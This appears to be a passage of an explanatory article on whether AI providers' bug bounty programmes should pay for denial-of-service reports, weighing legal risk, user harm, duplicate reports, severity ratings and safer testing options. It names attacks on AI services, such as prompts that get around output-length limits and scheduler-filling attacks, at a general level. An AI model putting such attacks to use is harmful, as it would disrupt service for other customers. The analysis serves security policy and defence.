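A deliberate DoS attack can be a crime even if the attacker has a valid account. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who knowingly sends information, code or a command and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization". Damage includes impaired availability, and a customer's permission to send prompts doesn't cover using them to cause an outage. The Justice Department's Computer Crime & Intellectual Property Section traces this part of the law to 1986, when Congress added a provision designed to cover malicious code and DoS attacks, among other things.

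In 2022 the Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition requires researchers to work in a way designed to avoid harming individuals or the public, so someone who set out to cause an outage would struggle to qualify.

A company's safe harbour doesn't bind other firms, so CISA's template tells agencies to check that their outside suppliers allow testing. An AI company that rents processors or sends its traffic through Cloudflare would need to do the same. All this gives companies good reason to be careful about tests, but they can still pay someone who reported a flaw without causing damage.

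### Harm to real users

Fully demonstrating a DoS attack causes an outage for people who never agreed to take part, whereas a researcher can demonstrate a data leak using two accounts of their own. The Department of Justice's advice on disclosure programmes notes that some organisations prohibit DoS attacks because they can disrupt normal operations.

On shared processors, a test meant to last a few seconds could interrupt a hospital's chatbot or an agent that has been working for hours.

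This is a very good reason to ban tests on live systems, but a programme can ban those tests and still pay for reports of DoS flaws. The delivery company DoorDash prohibits DoS tests, yet lists availability among the things its reward programme is meant to protect. In this area, it excludes only reports about self-DoS and missing rate limits with no further impact.

A company might still worry that payment would encourage dangerous tests, especially if it pays more for greater impact. GitHub deals with this by making the reward depend on the researcher's conduct. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* require researchers on the live site to use only projects they own and to stop immediately if they think they have affected availability. They don't need to show the full impact, because GitHub's security team can work it out. This removes most of the incentive to go further, though a researcher could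 still misjudge the first request.

### Telling a test from an attack

Engineers have to respond to an outage before they know who caused it, and they may blame the wrong person. One Christmas Eve, someone took down the website of the delivery company Deliveroo, which contacted Kettle because it thought he was responsible. If a company allowed DoS tests, attackers could also register as researchers and later claim that an outage was a test.

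Anthropic and DoorDash require researchers to include their HackerOne names in each request. These names help engineers identify the traffic to some extent, but they are public, so an attacker could use someone else's. A provider could instead give each researcher a secret code that works only for an agreed account, time and number of requests. Engineers would then know who was sending the traffic, but it could still disrupt the service for other customers.

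The problem is much smaller for small tests. A single request with an invalid number looks like an ordinary mistake and is unlikely to trigger an alarm. A researcher who finds a flaw by reading published code creates no test traffic to misinterpret.

### Floods and finite capacity

Every service has a limit. Suppose it has C seconds of processor time available each second, receives r requests a second, and needs c seconds of processor time for each. It falls behind when

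r × c > C.

If a service has 1,000 processors and an ordinary request needs 2 seconds of processor time, the service can handle 500 requests a second. Someone who sends 600 a second will overload it, but there is no new flaw to repair, because the provider already knew how many processors it had. Kettle criticises blanket exclusions of denial of service but accepts that companies may refuse reports about volumetric attacks like this one.

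Other attacks increase c, the work for each request. If a missing check lets one malformed request use 2,000 seconds of processor time, the attacker needs only one request every two seconds to use all the capacity. The provider may not have known about the missing check and can now add it.

GitHub divides reports in roughly this way. According to its *Ineligible submissions*, it doesn't pay for floods or missing rate limits, but it does pay for DoS flaws in its applications, such as a text-matching pattern that takes extremely long to process, much like the vLLM flaw with output patterns. The rule covers all the products in GitHub's programme, including parts of its AI coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. Microsoft owns GitHub but takes a different approach in its own Copilot programme, where it typically doesn't pay for DoS attacks.

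Prompts that cause very long reasoning are harder to classify. They increase c, but so do legitimate maths questions, and the model is working as designed. One possible test is whether a prompt causes more work than the provider meant to allow at that price. A prompt that bypassed the maximum output length would clearly meet this test, but one that used the full allowance would not. Kettle's proposed wording lets companies exclude "computational DoS" as well as floods, so even this prominent critic might exclude most prompts that require heavy computation.

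### Defence as continuing work

A reward programme works best when the company can fix the reported flaw and close the case. Protection against floods is never finished, because attackers change their traffic and the provider has to keep adjusting its filters and capacity. A report that some malicious traffic got through might be true every week and still not help the company decide what to change. GitHub gives a version of this reason when it says it already has "mitigation plans in place" for floods.

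Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* make a related distinction between security flaws, which need a fix, and abuse risks, which often come with a useful feature and need continuing protection. Under the March 2025 rules, Google nevertheless paid between $100 and $13,337 for reports of abuse risks. One example in the rules is a missing limit on how many contacts an app can look up, which spammers could use to build a database. The rules don't mention denial of service, but they show that a company can reward a useful report about a problem it will never completely solve.

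Many DoS flaws have a single fix. The vLLM developers capped the number of answers, and OpenAI ended the crawler problem by disabling an interface. Fill and Squeeze is harder to fix because each remedy disadvantages some honest customers, but a report comparing several remedies could still help the provider choose.

### Cheap and duplicate reports

Anyone with an account can look for a prompt that makes a model write too much, and an AI model can produce many variations of it. If each variation might earn a reward, a company could receive thousands of reports about the same weakness. This is a plausible reason for excluding denial of service, though none of the four companies gives it.

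*Recent trends in the work of the Django Security Team*, a February 2026 post, describes the burden on the developers of Django, a popular framework for building websites. The team wrote that almost every report was now a variation on an earlier flaw, including two DoS flaws it had just repaired. Duplicates arrived nearly every day, and the team attributed them to people using language models. The post doesn't mention rewards, so it doesn't show that payment causes the problem.

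People also use the DoS label too freely. *What is a Security Bug?* (2026), a post on a software developer's site, criticises reporters who apply it to programs that don't provide a service and so have none to deny.

Companies already have ways to avoid paying repeatedly for the same problem. Anthropic rewards only the first report of a flaw and pays once for several flaws with the same underlying cause. HackerOne's standards recommend paying in full for the first three reports that reveal a widespread problem, then paying one bonus for the rest. Under those standards, if 100 people reported different puzzles that all got around the same length limit, the company would owe three full rewards and a bonus. It could owe less if one report had already made the whole problem clear.

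These rules limit payments but not the time spent reading reports. Suppose an engineer needs two hours to check each report, and one in 50 describes a real, new flaw. The company then spends 100 hours to find each useful report, even if it pays nothing for the other 49. This is probably the most practical objection to paying for DoS reports, but it applies to other kinds of flaw too. The repetitive reports Django received also concerned flaws that could expose a database, and few people would suggest excluding those.

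A company can also require stronger evidence. GitHub has asked researchers to build a working demonstration to reduce noise in its queue of reports. For denial of service, a company could ask researchers to explain what causes the extra work and compare the request with a normal one, which they could do without slowing the service for anyone else.

### Outages and stolen data

An outage ends when the service recovers, though lost work and missed deadlines may remain. Once someone has copied medical records, the victim can't make them private again, so it makes sense for a company with limited money and staff to put data theft first. Red Hat does this in its severity ratings for AI flaws. It gives its two highest ratings to flaws that let attackers read, change or delete other users' data, or act on their behalf, and the next rating down, moderate, to flaws that cause conditions like a denial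 of service.

This is a good argument for smaller rewards, but not for paying nothing. Bugcrowd's ratings are closer together. Bugcrowd gives P1 to running code on a server, and P2 to the most serious DoS flaws in applications, the same rating as taking over accounts through a faulty sign-in system. For some blockchain software, it gives P1 to denial of service against a node, one of the computers that run the network.

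CVSS scores are lower when an attacker needs an account, but under HackerOne's standards, companies should ignore this requirement if anyone can sign up on their own and the attacker needs no other privileges. Anyone can open an account with a service such as ChatGPT, so an easy attack that completely blocked access to it would score 7.5 under this approach instead of 6.5.

HackerOne also counts deleted data as a loss of integrity, even though the owner can no longer use it. DoS flaws therefore look less harmful as a group partly because HackerOne puts some of the most permanent losses in another category.

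### The critics' case

Kettle used to think DoS flaws weren't worth serious research. He changed his mind after finding several by accident in how websites store copies of pages. An attacker could sometimes send one unusual request that produced an error page, which the site's cache would then save. Everyone who asked for the original page afterwards would see the error instead.

Kettle tested this without blocking anyone by adding a meaningless label to the page's address, so that the cache stored the error under an address only he used. The table gives the results for the sites he names. His colleague Gareth Heyes found the Instagram flaw.

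| Website | What other visitors would have seen | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | "Access denied" on parts of the site | $300 |
| HackerOne | A redirect to an address that didn't respond | $2,500 |
| Bitbucket | Error messages instead of pages | $1,800 |
| PayPal | A site without essential program files | $9,700 |
| Instagram | Unreadable pages in old browsers or through a proxy | $500, doubled for charity |
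| Twitter | A site without essential program files | Nothing, and no repair |

PayPal and Twitter received similar reports and responded very differently. Kettle wrote in PortSwigger's *Web Cache Entanglement* (2020) that he had received rewards of both $0 and $10,000 for flaws that needed only a single request. *Top DoS reports from HackerOne*, a list of publicly disclosed reports, also includes both large rewards and many of $0. The writing assistant Grammarly paid $10,500 for a flaw that could block any organisation's sign-in system, though the flaw could also have helped attackers take over accounts. HackerOne paid $2,500 for a report that uploading a large amount of text could overload its server. Since the list includes only public reports, it doesn't show how often companies pay.

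Other security professionals favour exceptions. *Hands-On Bug Hunting for Penetration Testers*, a textbook from Packt, explains that DoS attacks are usually out of scope because they are hard to prevent and often resemble legitimate traffic, but it makes an exception for a specific flaw that leaves a service more vulnerable. John Jackson, who wrote a book on running reward programmes, argues that exclusions should limit legal and financial risk, not discourage reports. In an extract in TechTarget's *How to determine out-of-scope bug bounty assets*, he asks managers to judge such reports fairly.

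The critics also worry that exclusions leave flaws unreported. Researchers have little reason to write a careful report that will earn nothing, and on some platforms a rejected report can lower their rating. Kettle noticed that he could block pages through caches but gave this little attention until companies began to pay him. Deliveroo's outage shows that attackers were using the same method. These examples make the worry credible, but nobody has shown how many DoS flaws in AI services go unreported because of the exclusion.

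### Alternatives to a blanket exclusion

Companies could accept more reports without inviting strangers to overload their services. Each option answers some objections better than others.

| | Objections it mostly answers | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Report without a demonstration | Harm to users, confusion with attacks | More weak and duplicate reports |
| Small proof on the researcher's own account | Harm to users, confusion with attacks, some weak reports | Little evidence about other customers |
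| Test system run by the provider | Harm to users, confusion with attacks | Duplicates, and a small system is easy to flood |
| Invited load test | Confusion with attacks, duplicates | Some risk to users if live machines are involved |

A researcher could describe the suspected cause of a DoS flaw without demonstrating it, and let the company test it. Google already asks people to report a potential flaw as soon as they find it and says its reward panel will consider the maximum impact. Elsewhere in the same rules, however, Google says it judges the impact the report demonstrates, not what might be possible. Anthropic normally requires a working demonstration. If either company accepted DoS reports without one, the main burden would be the time its engineers spent testing them. It could save some of that time by accepting only reports that name a particular missing check or limit.

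Someone who suspects that a prompt gets around a length limit can test it on their own account by sending it once and counting the tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, a 30,000-token answer costs 30 cents, and 100 repetitions cost $30. A provider could refund that money for valid reports.

However, such a proof can look like self-DoS, which HackerOne normally excludes unless the same method can harm a different account. GitHub likewise treats heavy use of a customer's own online workspace as a billing or quota issue. The researcher would have to explain why the extra work could affect other people, and the company would have to check that explanation itself. This would work well for a missing limit but poorly for an attack on shared memory, where the effect depends on other customers' requests.

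GitHub sells a version of its software that customers can run on their own machines. It sets no limits on DoS research on that version, and strongly prefers such research to tests on its public site. According to Bugcrowd's *DoS Scope Clarifications and Report Guidelines*, Atlassian, which makes software for office teams, excludes all DoS reports for its cloud products, but for products that customers run themselves it excludes only floods, missing rate limits, resource exhaustion and similar attacks. These exclusions would still rule out most attacks that make a model generate too much text.

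Researchers can't install Claude or ChatGPT on their own machines, so the AI companies would have to run the test systems. A machine with eight H100 processors would cost about $3,700 a week, or $192,000 a year, at the October price of $21.92 an hour. A provider could study the scheduler using a small open model on one H100 for about $460 a week. Staff would also need to update the software, simulate other customers, and restart the system after a crash.

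Researchers could use a test system to try memory attacks and repeat them after a fix. The company would have to ignore reports of attacks that only filled one small machine, and check whether the same attack could work at the size of the real service, since even eight processors were enough to defeat Fill and Squeeze at its original strength.

The company could invite a few researchers to try larger attacks at an agreed time. It would cap the traffic, watch the effect on simulated customers, and keep a way to stop the test immediately. Using 100 of the eight-processor machines for four hours would cost about $8,800 at the same price, plus staff time and any work the machines could have done for customers. If the test reached equipment owned by a cloud company or Cloudflare, the owner would also need to agree.

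Paying each participant a fixed fee would avoid encouraging many small reports or unnecessarily destructive tests. The company could also learn whether its filters, limits and schedulers work together under heavy load, which a report about a single request can't show. But it would still need to accept reports from people it hadn't invited, since a customer might discover a flaw during ordinary work.
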